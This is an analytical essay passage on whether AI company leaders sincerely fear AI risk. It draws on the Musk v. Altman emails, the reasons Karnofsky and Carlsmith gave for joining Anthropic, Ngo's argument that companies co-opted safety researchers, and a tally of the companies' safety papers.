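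These dates refute the claim that executives made up the idea, but they are much weaker evidence about why so many people came to hear of it. One reader who commented on Grace's post agreed that nobody had invented AI risk as marketing, but would not rule out that companies were using it that way. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* takes this further, noting that a 2016 American government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not include societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the words of that May's extinction statement. The idea was at least fifteen years old by then, so its age can't explain why politicians adopted it when they did. The executives' signatures probably helped, but so did ChatGPT, which had given millions of people their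 first direct experience of a capable AI system. Grace's account also shows that the public was interested before the companies had much to sell. Her survey was the 16th most discussed research paper of 2017, according to Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of research online.

### An odd way to sell a product

In Obsolete, the journalist Garrison Lovely surveyed what technology executives had said about extinction to test the claim that Big Tech was behind the doomsday story. He reasoned that if the story served the industry's interests, industry leaders should be spreading it. In December 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, and most of their chief executives dismissed the danger or avoided the subject.

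Lovely also retells a story from *Genius Makers*, by the reporter Cade Metz. When Zuckerberg first met Musk, in 2014, he wanted to persuade Musk to stop talking about AI risk, and he had invited several Facebook researchers to help. According to Metz, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. So at least one well-informed businessman expected talk of catastrophe to bring regulation and saw that as a disadvantage.

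The leaders of the AI companies had also become more cheerful as their companies grew, whereas Lovely would expect the opposite if fear brought in money. He thought investors, lawyers and regulators had pressured the leaders, although he allowed that they might simply have changed their minds. That pattern has not lasted. Amodei set out the dangers at length in January 2026, and all three leaders endorsed a slowdown that September, when their companies were far larger than in 2024.

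Lovely's comparison also has a weakness, because Apple and Amazon have plenty to sell besides AI, while a young company that asks investors for billions to build superintelligence has more reason to make its technology sound momentous. The silence of Apple's chief executive is therefore only modest evidence about Altman's motives. Lovely himself concluded that most of the industry did not want regulation, whatever it said, noting that Google, OpenAI and Meta had all fought SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have imposed binding safety rules.

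He also had private testimony from an employee of one of the companies, whom he asked in about 2023 whether the main founders took extinction seriously. The employee claimed to have discussed it "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings", and wrote that it was usually "quite a genuine concern". Lovely added that this matched his own experience of reporting on the industry. The New York Times reporter Kevin Roose got a similar impression from Anthropic's staff when he visited in 2023. "Dread was a dominant theme", he wrote, in a passage that Willison (2023) quotes. Roose felt like a food writer at a fashionable new restaurant where the kitchen staff only wanted to talk about food poisoning. An anonymous employee has a stake in the company's reputation, and Anthropic's staff knew they were talking to a reporter, so both accounts are weaker evidence than a record that people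 made without expecting the public to see it.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Such a record exists for OpenAI. In 2024, Musk sued the company, Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, accusing them of betraying its non-profit mission. The case made hundreds of pages of emails, texts and notes public, and OpenAI published some of the emails itself in its own defence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, compiled by a LessWrong user, contains many of the emails, and Hayden Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, in The Verge, lists the trial exhibits.

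The founders discussed safety from the start. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk about building AI before Google did and proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit. He added that it would obviously "aggressively support all regulation". In June he wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement". In October he suggested a safety board, starting with himself and Musk, as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. In November he planned bylaws requiring the board's consent to release any technology that might compromise humanity's safety, and he planned to mention this requirement in researchers' employment contracts.

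OpenAI had no customers then, and the public could not see these emails, so Altman can't have written them to advertise a product. But Musk was rich and already feared AI, and the October email that proposed the safety board also asked him for more than $100 million. An insincere person might have written the same emails to win over such a donor.

Musk's own messages are harder to dismiss, because he was providing the money. In November 2015 he offered to spend less time on his other companies to help OpenAI. He wrote that if he really believed AI might soon threaten humanity's existence, "then action should follow belief." Five months later he asked Jensen Huang of Nvidia for an early supercomputer for OpenAI, which he described as a non-profit trying to develop safe AGI and "hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

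Much of the fear in these messages was about who would control AGI. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be really bad if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2018 his aide Shivon Zilis texted him that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down. OpenAI's other founders came to fear Musk in the same way. During negotiations over a for-profit company in September 2017, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that the plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that OpenAI existed partly to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". The fear seems to have been real, but it can also lead a person to race, since the obvious way to stop someone else from controlling AGI is to build it first.

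Hassabis was worried about OpenAI too. In January 2016 he wrote to Musk to object to interviews in which OpenAI's founders had praised open-source AI, meaning AI that anyone can copy and modify. He said that openness would not "magically solve the safety problem" and might increase the danger. His name is hidden in the archive, but a later version of The Verge's list identifies him. He was writing to a competitor, but safety-concerned researchers were making the same argument, and he linked to a blog post that made it. Sutskever replied to his colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as AGI came closer, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup". At the time, OpenAI publicly justified openness by its benefits to humanity.

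Recruitment comes up repeatedly. In December 2015, when Musk and Altman were drafting the announcement of OpenAI, with its promise to benefit humanity free of any need to make money, Musk wrote that the announcement's whole point was "to attract top talent". In January 2018 Brockman sent Musk a plan for the next few years, in which he wrote, "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground". To keep it, he wrote, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit and put increasing effort into safety work, which he called a "fig leaf" at other institutions. He added, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

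Brockman appears to have believed both the first of those lines, which a cynic might quote, and the last, which an admirer might. He seems to have seen no conflict between them, because a good reputation would help OpenAI hire the people it needed to build AGI safely. In the same email he said OpenAI was on course to solve safety, "at least in broad strokes", within three years. More than eight years later, OpenAI's chief scientist said that nobody had solved alignment well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer.

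In a July 2017 plan, Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed to be "in the business of building safe AGI": the best AI results each year, many more chips, more staff, and an overwhelming advantage in hardware. The list did not include any safety research.

### Money and the non-profit promise

The same documents contain the strongest evidence against the founders' sincerity. In their September 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years "drive our decisions", and that this was why they had not questioned Musk's control sooner. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement, and asked whether AGI was really what drove him most and how it fitted in with his political ambitions. In the reply that later became public, Altman wrote that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure, but he did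 not answer their questions.

Brockman was blunter in his private notes, writing that month, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" (Fortune, 2026). In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a non-profit, he wrote about whether they could honestly say so. The passage Fortune quotes is about what they could say about their commitment if they changed course three months later, though The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial* summarises the notes as calling the non-profit mission "a lie". Brockman knew, at least, that the assurance might turn out to be false. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, quoted the notes in January 2026 when she sent the case to trial.

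Other documents support the view that the founders were sincere. In August 2018 Altman told Musk that he did not expect to take any shares in OpenAI's new company because he was "not doing this for the money anyway". Earlier that year, when the founders were considering selling a digital currency to raise money, Altman consulted OpenAI's safety team and passed on its many concerns. The founders dropped the idea soon afterwards, although Musk's stated objection was that OpenAI would lose its credibility. Safety-concerned donors also had some influence. According to Zilis's notes from 2017, Altman told her that Karnofsky was annoyed by the move towards a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI stayed a non-profit.

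By 2022 the tone had changed, at least in one email. That October, two months before ChatGPT came out, Altman wrote to OpenAI's board proposing to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do it before a competitor did. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and that it "makes it harder for new efforts to get funded". Someone worried about a race might want fewer competitors for the sake of safety, but Altman gives no such reason in the passage.

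These documents are still a partial record. OpenAI and Musk's lawyers each chose documents that would help their side, many lines remain blacked out, and people often settle delicate matters by phone. The documents also cover only one of the companies, OpenAI. Nobody has released comparable files from Anthropic, and Hassabis appears in these mostly as a rival whom other people feared.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April 2026. Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Altman testified that only a for-profit could raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, and that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and pass that control to his children. Altman also said the co-founders felt that no single person should control AGI, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend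 off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). That account fits the 2017 emails. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that an OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him about safety. By the time of the trial, Musk owned a competing AI company, so he also had a commercial motive for the suit.

Musk asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's report on the verdict. He lost on 18 May, when the nine jurors found after two hours of deliberation that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) explains. Musk said he would appeal. The court did not find that OpenAI's founders had been sincere. Because the case was decided on the filing deadline, the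 jurors never considered whether the founders had broken their promises in order to enrich themselves, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* noted.

### Why safety-concerned researchers joined Anthropic

For Anthropic, the best evidence of this kind comes from people who had feared AI for years before working there and have explained why they took the job. Holden Karnofsky gave his reasons to the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025, a few months after he joined. On a scale from 0 to 10, he rated humanity's handling of the arrival of AGI "probably pretty close to a 0". But he thought a company at the frontier could reduce the danger in ways that nobody else could.

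The first way was to invent safety measures and make them cheap, so that other companies would copy them. Karnofsky modelled this on a farm animal campaign that Open Philanthropy had funded. Activists had spent years trying to turn people vegan or get factory farming banned. The new campaign asked companies to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs, which cost them little, and once a few had agreed, many others followed. Karnofsky called it probably Open Philanthropy's most successful programme. He thought AI companies could likewise adopt many measures that would make the world a lot safer without falling behind in the race. Somebody had to work out which measures would do this, and a company with a leading model could show that they were practical.

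He also hoped for a "race to the top". If a company attracts better recruits by being responsible, its competitors have a reason to become responsible too, and may come up with measures of their own. Finally, a company with powerful and popular models can study how they behave in testing and ordinary use and publish what it finds, whatever its competitors do. But Karnofsky saw no way to make the risk really low unless governments forced every company to follow the same rules.

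Many people told Holden Karnofsky that working for an AI company was unethical because it meant joining a race that everyone would rather slow down. He replied that most of those in the race did not want to slow down and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. Some did not believe in the danger, he said, and some perhaps did not care. He began his case for Anthropic by saying he was not neutral. His wife, Daniela Amodei, is its president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company. He said this was part of why he had joined, since nobody would have seen him as independent at a non-profit either.

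The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025 and published a long essay about the decision. He had led Open Philanthropy's team investigating how much was at stake in advanced AI. At Anthropic he was going to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how it should behave. He thought this might be the best way for him to help. He also thought Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, though he was less sure than he would have liked.

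The essay is at least as much a list of doubts as a defence. Carlsmith gave a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's would destroy humanity's entire future, and wrote that Anthropic itself had a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He did not think any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. The best plan he knew of was to hope for luck or have AI systems "solve the problem for us". He wrote that in a wiser world, nobody would allow any of these companies to go ahead.

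He also worried about how the job might affect him and his field. Anthropic already employed so many safety-concerned researchers that the field might suffer from groupthink or become unwilling to criticise the company, and he was adding one more. His colleagues, salary and shares might change his views, so he planned to arrange his finances to be able to afford to leave. Anthropic would have to approve anything he wrote about his work there, but he could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He feared that people would take his move as an endorsement of everything Anthropic did, and wrote the essay partly to prevent that. He expected to be substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders.

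Karnofsky and Carlsmith had both studied AI risk for years before they joined Anthropic, and Carlsmith in particular had published his views at length, so they did not adopt the concern to suit an employer. Their reasons for joining are good evidence that sincere people work at Anthropic, but weaker evidence about its leaders. Karnofsky is close to those leaders but has an obvious interest in defending them, and Carlsmith wrote his reasons before he had worked there.

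### Sincere belief and convenient conclusions

A person can be sincerely afraid of AI and still reason towards whatever suits him, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Altman decided that since nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. Hassabis wanted a single careful group to build it, and his own company was the obvious candidate. Amodei thought alignment research needed powerful models, and later founded a company to build them. Each of them might have been right, but they all concluded that the danger required the work they most wanted to do. Yudkowsky and Soares started from much the same fear and concluded that nobody should do that work. People usually can't detect motivated reasoning in themselves. The 2017 confession by Brockman and Sutskever is unusual because they noticed and admitted that money had been guiding their decisions.

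People who start companies to build AGI also probably expect it to transform the world, and someone who expects that can easily imagine it going badly. The reader who commented on Grace's post suggested that this partly explains why the leaders of all three companies talk about risk. It would also help explain Lovely's contrast with Apple and Amazon, whose chief executives did not get their jobs by believing in AGI. If so, the founders' fear is real, but their sharing it adds little to the evidence that AI is dangerous, because people without strong views about AI rarely found such companies.

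Sincerity is not always reassuring, either. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, has come to believe from talking to people connected to the companies that their commitment to futurist ideas drives much of their irresponsible behaviour. He was writing about an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which he thought OpenAI had been negligent. He suspected that OpenAI's staff had excused the risk because they believed they were serving a far grander goal. On this account, a cynical company might be safer because it would worry about lawsuits.

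Even a sincere leader does not control all of a company's investors, competitors and employees. When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, the draft announcement said the founders had been "afraid" that becoming a for-profit would mean giving up their mission. They capped investors' returns and put the non-profit's board in charge, which suggests they did not expect good intentions to be enough. Carlsmith thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so "despite all the commercial and institutional momentum to the contrary".

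## The view that the companies absorbed the optimists

Carlsmith feared that a job at Anthropic would change his views and make his field less willing to criticise the company. Some observers think this has already happened to much of the field. In their view, the companies co-opted the optimists and gained both credibility and better products from them. This could have happened even if every researcher was sincere.

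Richard Ngo makes the fullest case for this view in *What just happened?*, subtitled "Pragmatism and Pessimization". Pessimization is his word for bringing about the opposite of what you set out to achieve. He argues that people at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic who wanted to make AI safe did a great deal to make it powerful. He worked at two of these companies and includes himself in the criticism.

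### How it could happen without a plan

An AI company can end up with optimists about alignment even if it never asks applicants what they believe. Researchers who think alignment is hopeless for now have little reason to apply, while those who think it is tractable can go there to work on the most capable models. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, has estimated that about 55 per cent of the safety people in effective altruism, weighted by talent, work at Anthropic. He based the estimate on his own spreadsheets and judgement of talent, and another participant in the discussion doubted it.

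These researchers lend credibility to the companies they join. Christiano had a reputation for careful thought, and his predictions about the pace of AI turned out well. According to Ngo, people took this as evidence that OpenAI's whole strategy was sound, including the parts that Christiano opposed in private. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, only an endorsement of its safety team.

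DeepMind used its safety team as a reason not to worry, according to a comment on Ngo's essay by someone who joined the company's communications and policy staff in 2018. Researchers who were asked about existential risk were supposed to reply that such alarmism came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" because a team of experts was building it, then turn the conversation to health or climate. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal lobbying. The commenter blamed middle managers who did not realise that AGI might be near, rather than DeepMind's leaders. This is one person's recollection, but few outsiders could have known about the guidance.

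The next step is to describe product improvements as alignment work. This is easy to do honestly, because a model that does what its user wants is both better aligned and more useful. Ngo describes how the label "alignment" came to cover more kinds of work. Some researchers worked directly on the hard parts of the problem. Christiano's experiments with human feedback were supposed to lead to more research of that kind, and Amodei's larger language models were supposed to make experiments like Christiano's possible. By that point, building the most capable model in the world counted as helping with alignment.

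Other people in the field might have objected, but few did so in public. Some were friends or former colleagues of the people they would have had to criticise, and many hoped to influence the companies. While writing his essay, Ngo reread an old forum post by Adam Shimi, one of the few before ChatGPT to discuss the field's reluctance to criticise AI companies. He found that he had strongly downvoted it, probably because he feared alienating OpenAI. He writes that he was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was". He also admits that the appeal of money, prestige or closeness to power often draws people to such jobs, and that this appeal was a large part of why he joined OpenAI.

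The last step is that the public mainly hears from the reassuring half of the field. The evidence for this is weaker, since the heads of all three companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction and gave many other warnings. But a company can warn of a danger and still reassure people that it can handle it. Optimists inside the company make the reassurance more believable, and pessimists dispute it more than they dispute the warnings.

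Ordinary rewards can produce this result without anyone planning it. Jan Kulveit, who works with the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, gave an example in reply to Ngo. At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them a scratchpad to think on. It did not publish these ideas and went on with theoretical work. Kulveit wrote that the group got almost no credit for holding back and struggled for a time to keep staff and raise money. A group that had pursued the same ideas would probably have grown and become better known. Over many years, people who did not hold back would come to occupy the field's most visible positions.

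### From human feedback to ChatGPT

Ngo's best example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Around 2018, safety researchers were discussing several proposals for scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI on work they can't judge unaided. Geoffrey Irving proposed debate, in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments and a person picks the winner. Christiano proposed having a person work with many copies of a trusted AI, training a stronger AI to imitate the team, and then repeating the process with the stronger AI. Jan Leike had a third proposal, which Ngo thinks may have been equivalent to the others.

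These researchers' engineering work was much simpler. In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and others trained AI agents in video games and robot simulations. One early task was a backflip. The training relied on people comparing short clips of the agents' behaviour, and they had to judge less than 1 per cent of the agents' interactions with their surroundings.

OpenAI's researchers then applied the method to language models in a series of papers, ending with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Raters preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Human feedback had made up for a more than hundredfold difference in size, which would have been valuable even to a company that cared only about sales.

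Meanwhile John Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the beginning, was working on WebGPT, which let a GPT model browse the internet. Ngo remembers him explaining that this was an alignment project because, roughly, a model that can look things up will be more honest. This persuaded several researchers who cared about alignment to work on WebGPT. But someone then on OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team wrote in another comment that they had argued with everyone involved that this was obviously a bad justification.

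Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with techniques from InstructGPT. A researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the human feedback but dropped the unreliable browsing. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Ngo doesn't remember how the team justified the launch, but he expects they thought someone else would release a chatbot if they didn't. The most likely competitors also had safety-concerned researchers in leading roles. At DeepMind, Irving started work in 2020 on Gopher, the company's first large language model, and then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hassabis had doubted that this would work, but later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Anthropic had an early version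 of Claude, and Ngo credits the company with not releasing it before ChatGPT came out. If he is right about all three companies, people who feared a race took part in one because they expected the others to do so.

Christiano, Irving and Leike had justified human feedback as a step towards scalable oversight. Ngo thinks the next step never really came. He knows of only two attempts at OpenAI to do more principled research on scalable oversight, and neither went far. His judgement is too strong for the field as a whole, because by 2023 researchers had run experiments in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, to imitate people supervising superhuman AI, and in 2026 Anthropic had a team devoted to scalable oversight. But the products arrived years before any reliable method of overseeing superhuman AI.

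### Christiano's defence of the work

Christiano later defended his work on human feedback. He doubts it was very important to ChatGPT, which he thinks would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had instead trained it to imitate examples of good conversations. If so, his research did little to start the race. He also argues that avoiding human feedback would have hidden how capable language models already were, so people would have found out later and reacted more abruptly. And he has argued that language models are a safer route to AGI than systems that learn mainly by trial and error.

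Ngo finds the first of these arguments suspect because of the InstructGPT result. As he reads it, the larger model that lost the comparison had already learned from examples of good answers, so imitation alone was not enough. He also cites Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, which produced "fairly unhinged outputs" and which he says OpenAI and Microsoft did not train with human feedback. But Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, told him that the InstructGPT figure probably exaggerates the benefit, because the model was trained to please the same raters who judged the results. Ngo first replied that this did not change his point much, then conceded that it might reduce the effect a lot. He still thinks it is telling that Christiano did not discuss the result in his defence.

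In a long reply to *What just happened?*, Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, defended the decision to begin with human feedback. He argued that if researchers had skipped this simple method and gone straight to debate, they could not have known whether a success came from the debate or only from the human judgements that came with it. Marks said he would have made the same choices as Christiano at most points. He also thought that today's models would be more dangerous if companies had built them some other way, for instance without a readable record of their reasoning.

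Christiano also had support from Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist. A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised an early human-feedback paper on summarising text because the researchers had measured how the method breaks down when training pushes too hard for high ratings. Ngo called this surprising and said it moved him a little towards thinking the research had been a reasonable bet that looks bad in hindsight. This is a substantial concession, because his case depends on the researchers having fooled themselves, and people can lose a reasonable bet without fooling themselves.

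### The overhang argument

Christiano's point about hiding what models can do is one version of the overhang argument, which safety-concerned researchers often used to justify building more capable AI. An overhang is unused resources that could suddenly make AI much stronger. Suppose companies could find $100 billion for a single training run in an emergency. If the largest run so far cost $1 billion, spending could jump a hundredfold, perhaps within a year or two. If it cost $10 billion, spending could jump only tenfold. Christiano preferred that the runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because progress at the dangerous stage would be more gradual and people would have more time to react. Altman used a similar argument for moving quickly.

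Ngo objects that early work usually lets people do more later. Christiano himself had argued that AI would speed up AI research gradually, so progress made now should compound. Overhang arguments avoid this objection only if something else holds progress back. But people used them at different times to defend faster progress in algorithms, more investment, and greater public awareness of what AI could do, each time assuming that some other constraint would stay in place. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the limiting factor is always whatever safety-concerned people haven't started working on yet.

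The supply of chips, which takes years to expand, was the best candidate for a fixed constraint. But impressive AI also leads people to build more chip factories and data centres. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of the growth in America's real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. He had believed Altman's claim that faster progress would use up the hardware overhang, until he heard that Altman was planning to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to it. Ngo adds that many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could explosively improve its own software without new chips. If that happens, the work that people justified by the overhang will have made it happen sooner.

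One commenter replied that Ngo had misunderstood the argument, which was that building AI faster would bring dangerous AI sooner but slow progress after that point, when researchers and governments would learn the most from it. Even AI that was improving its own software would do so more slowly if fewer chips existed. This answers Ngo's point about self-improvement, but the commenter granted that early demonstrations might attract more investment in hardware, which could undermine the argument. The overhang arguments are the weakest part of the optimists' case, since even Marks, an Anthropic researcher who defended most of Christiano's other reasons, thought they looked "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

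### The researchers who founded Anthropic

Remmelt Ellen made a similar criticism of Anthropic in a long 2025 history. Ellen has supported research teams at AI Safety Camp, a programme for people entering the field. He followed eight people who worked together at OpenAI and went on to found, lead or advise Anthropic. In his view, they acted as "moderate accelerationists" from the start, while sincerely believing that they were making AI safer.

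Much of his evidence about OpenAI comes from Karen Hao's book. Before GPT-3, researchers considered a model large if they trained it on a few dozen chips. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once. Some colleagues suggested scaling up more gradually, but Amodei insisted. He argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could and then hold it back, which would give his team time to make it safe before competitors caught up.

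That plan depended on OpenAI being willing to wait. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers, and researchers at Google, DeepMind and Facebook started pressing for their own models. According to Ellen, Amodei felt that Altman had misled him. The episode supports the idea that a company can take what it wants from safety-concerned researchers and discard their conditions.

Ellen also blames the group for publishing its methods. In January 2020 Amodei, Kaplan and colleagues released a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters. It showed other companies that larger models would probably be better. Ngo originally cited the paper as evidence that Amodei would not hold anything back, but he withdrew the claim after readers told him the team had delayed publication by about six months. One reader had heard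 that Amodei opposed publishing it at all.

In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it generally did not publish research on capabilities because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The following month TechCrunch reported on an investor pitch in which Anthropic planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time. Ellen sees a cycle in which safety-concerned people backed DeepMind, lost faith in it and backed OpenAI, then lost faith in OpenAI and backed Anthropic. Each time, the new company used their support to get started and later depended on much larger investors.

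He also borrows a term from Liron Shapira, "tractability-washing", for making a safety problem look more solvable than it is. His example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. OpenAI promoted this research as a way to understand its models, while the researchers' colleagues were making the models much larger and harder to understand.

Ellen says that he did not write a balanced analysis. He thinks that nobody can make AGI safe, so in his view no amount of safety research could have justified the speed-up. He also admits to understating the role of people outside the group, including Alec Radford, who created GPT-1 with Sutskever. "Absorbed" is an odd description of Amodei, who ran much of OpenAI's research and then started his own company. If co-optation happened at Anthropic, the founders did it by absorbing researchers, donors and friends who might otherwise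 have criticised them.

### The argument over candour

In April 2026 Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, accused "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people" of playing down their fears for strategic reasons. He said they expected AI to become vastly superhuman soon but refused to speculate about dangers that nobody could yet observe. He also said they demanded proof that alignment was impossible before they would worry, demanded proof that governments could cooperate before they would try diplomacy, and avoided sounding alarmed to have more influence later. Bensinger thought that experts with such complicated motives make it hard for everyone else to understand what is going on, whereas people know how to allow for someone who just wants to make money.

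Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety non-profit Redwood Research and talks regularly with people who worked on AI at Open Philanthropy, replied that Bensinger had no idea what those people believed. He said they had started studying misaligned superintelligence in detail many years earlier and had never pressed him to play down his own concerns. He named Karnofsky and Carlsmith, among others. Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50 per cent, and had said that the world would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did.

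Shlegeris accepted more of the charge against Anthropic. He agreed that Amodei and Kaplan were reluctant to worry about dangers without data, and that it was somewhat reasonable to accuse the company of demanding more proof from supporters of diplomacy than from optimists about alignment. But he did not think Anthropic's leaders saw themselves as coordinating with the rest of the field to keep quiet. He believed Amodei honestly put the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5 per cent, though he called Amodei's position "indefensible on the merits".

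Habryka then argued that Shlegeris had defended the wrong people against the charge. Few of those he named still worked for the funder, and Habryka thought the description fitted its current head fairly well, along with Anthropic's leaders. Bensinger apologised for needlessly confusing wording and said that many of the funder's past and present staff had very reasonable views, but he still thought much of his criticism of the wider culture was right. The writer Scott Alexander defended the strategy of working inside companies, arguing that the race would have been worse without safety-concerned people in it.

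The people in this argument mostly relied on private conversations and their impressions of one another, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Karnofsky's public statements count strongly against the charge in his case. For Amodei, the important question is whether he is less worried than his critics or only sounds less worried. He could be reassuring the public either way, but he would be deliberately misleading it only in the second case.

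### What the companies chose to study

If commercial interests shaped the companies' safety research, they should also have affected which problems the companies studied. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams looked for every paper on safe AI development that Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and assigned each to the research approach that fitted it best.

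| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability: understanding what happens inside a model | 19 |
| Robustness: behaving well on unusual inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Studying and reducing power-seeking | 3 |
| Making AI honest | 3 |
| Safety by design, for instance with formal proofs | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous skills | 2 |
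| Demonstrations of deception or other misbehaviour, built for study | 1 |
| Safety when many AI systems interact | 0 |
| Controlling AI that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback came first by a wide margin, and it also did the most to make chatbots useful. The companies had published nothing on limiting the damage from a model that turned out to be misaligned, which is the research a pessimist would expect to need. Delaney and colleagues also considered which research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. They expected the companies to have little additional reason in future to build demonstrations of misalignment, study interacting systems or design AI that is safe from the start. Progress in these areas might therefore be slow unless governments, universities or donors paid for it.

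But the second-largest group of papers was on interpretability, which has much less obvious commercial value than human feedback. Safety-concerned researchers had also chosen to work on human feedback years before companies had chatbots to sell, so its popularity might reflect what those researchers believed. The count leaves out unpublished research, and companies may have good reasons to keep some of it secret, such as not showing attackers how to get round their defences. The count also ends in July 2024, so it covers how the companies behaved around the launch of ChatGPT and soon afterwards, but not what they study now.

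Safety and usefulness overlap in tests as well as in papers. A contributor to *Safetywashing*, a study of safety benchmarks, wrote in a comment on Ngo's essay that about half of the benchmarks studied were highly correlated with a model's general capability. These included tests of how well models matched human preferences. A company could therefore improve its scores on many safety tests just by building a more capable model. The researchers recommended that anyone proposing a safety benchmark report this correlation, so that readers could see how much the benchmark measured safety in particular.

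### How to tell absorption from honest agreement

An optimist at an AI company could reply that they work there because they think alignment is tractable, and that they would think so anywhere. One check is whether people changed their minds after taking the job. Christiano had developed his main theory of oversight before he joined OpenAI, and Karnofsky and Carlsmith had also formed their views before they went to Anthropic, which suggests that all three honestly agree with the companies. The companies could still have absorbed the field, because a company that hires only people who already agree with it can fill the debate with friendly experts without changing anyone's mind. Detecting that would require comparing those experts with equally well-informed researchers who have no ties to the companies, and few such researchers exist.

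A gap between what people say in private and in public is stronger evidence of absorption. Christiano opposed the rapid scaling of language models inside OpenAI, and at least one colleague disputed the case for WebGPT, but the public heard about neither disagreement at the time. Employees can have several reasons for silence, including legal limits on what they may say. Marks has a more innocent reason: he wants readers to be able to take his words at face value, so he tries to write only about technical questions he understands and avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for any group. He has still said things that do not help his employer recruit, such as that someone who wants to improve the world is very unlikely to do best by speeding up their favourite AI company. He also recommended several independent organisations and government institutes, along with the companies' own safety teams.

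Departures are also evidence about people's motives. Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton left OpenAI for a small organisation that does theoretical research on alignment. One of Ngo's readers thought this was hard to explain if they had mainly wanted prestige and influence. Ngo replied that people get less out of working at an AI company after a few years, so he would expect some to leave anyway. He may be right, but his theory becomes difficult to test if it can explain both staying and leaving. He also writes that no Anthropic employee has publicly resigned over the company's shift towards building the most capable models. He thinks employees got used to the shift gradually, but an honest change of mind would also explain the lack of resignations.

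Ngo's most practical suggestion is that people should state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit publicly when those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Ngo argues that if Amodei had publicly said that Anthropic would not push the frontier, employees and outsiders could have responded when it began to. Researchers could do the same for their projects. Someone who worked on human feedback as a step towards better oversight could have said how long they would wait for the next step before concluding that the plan had failed.

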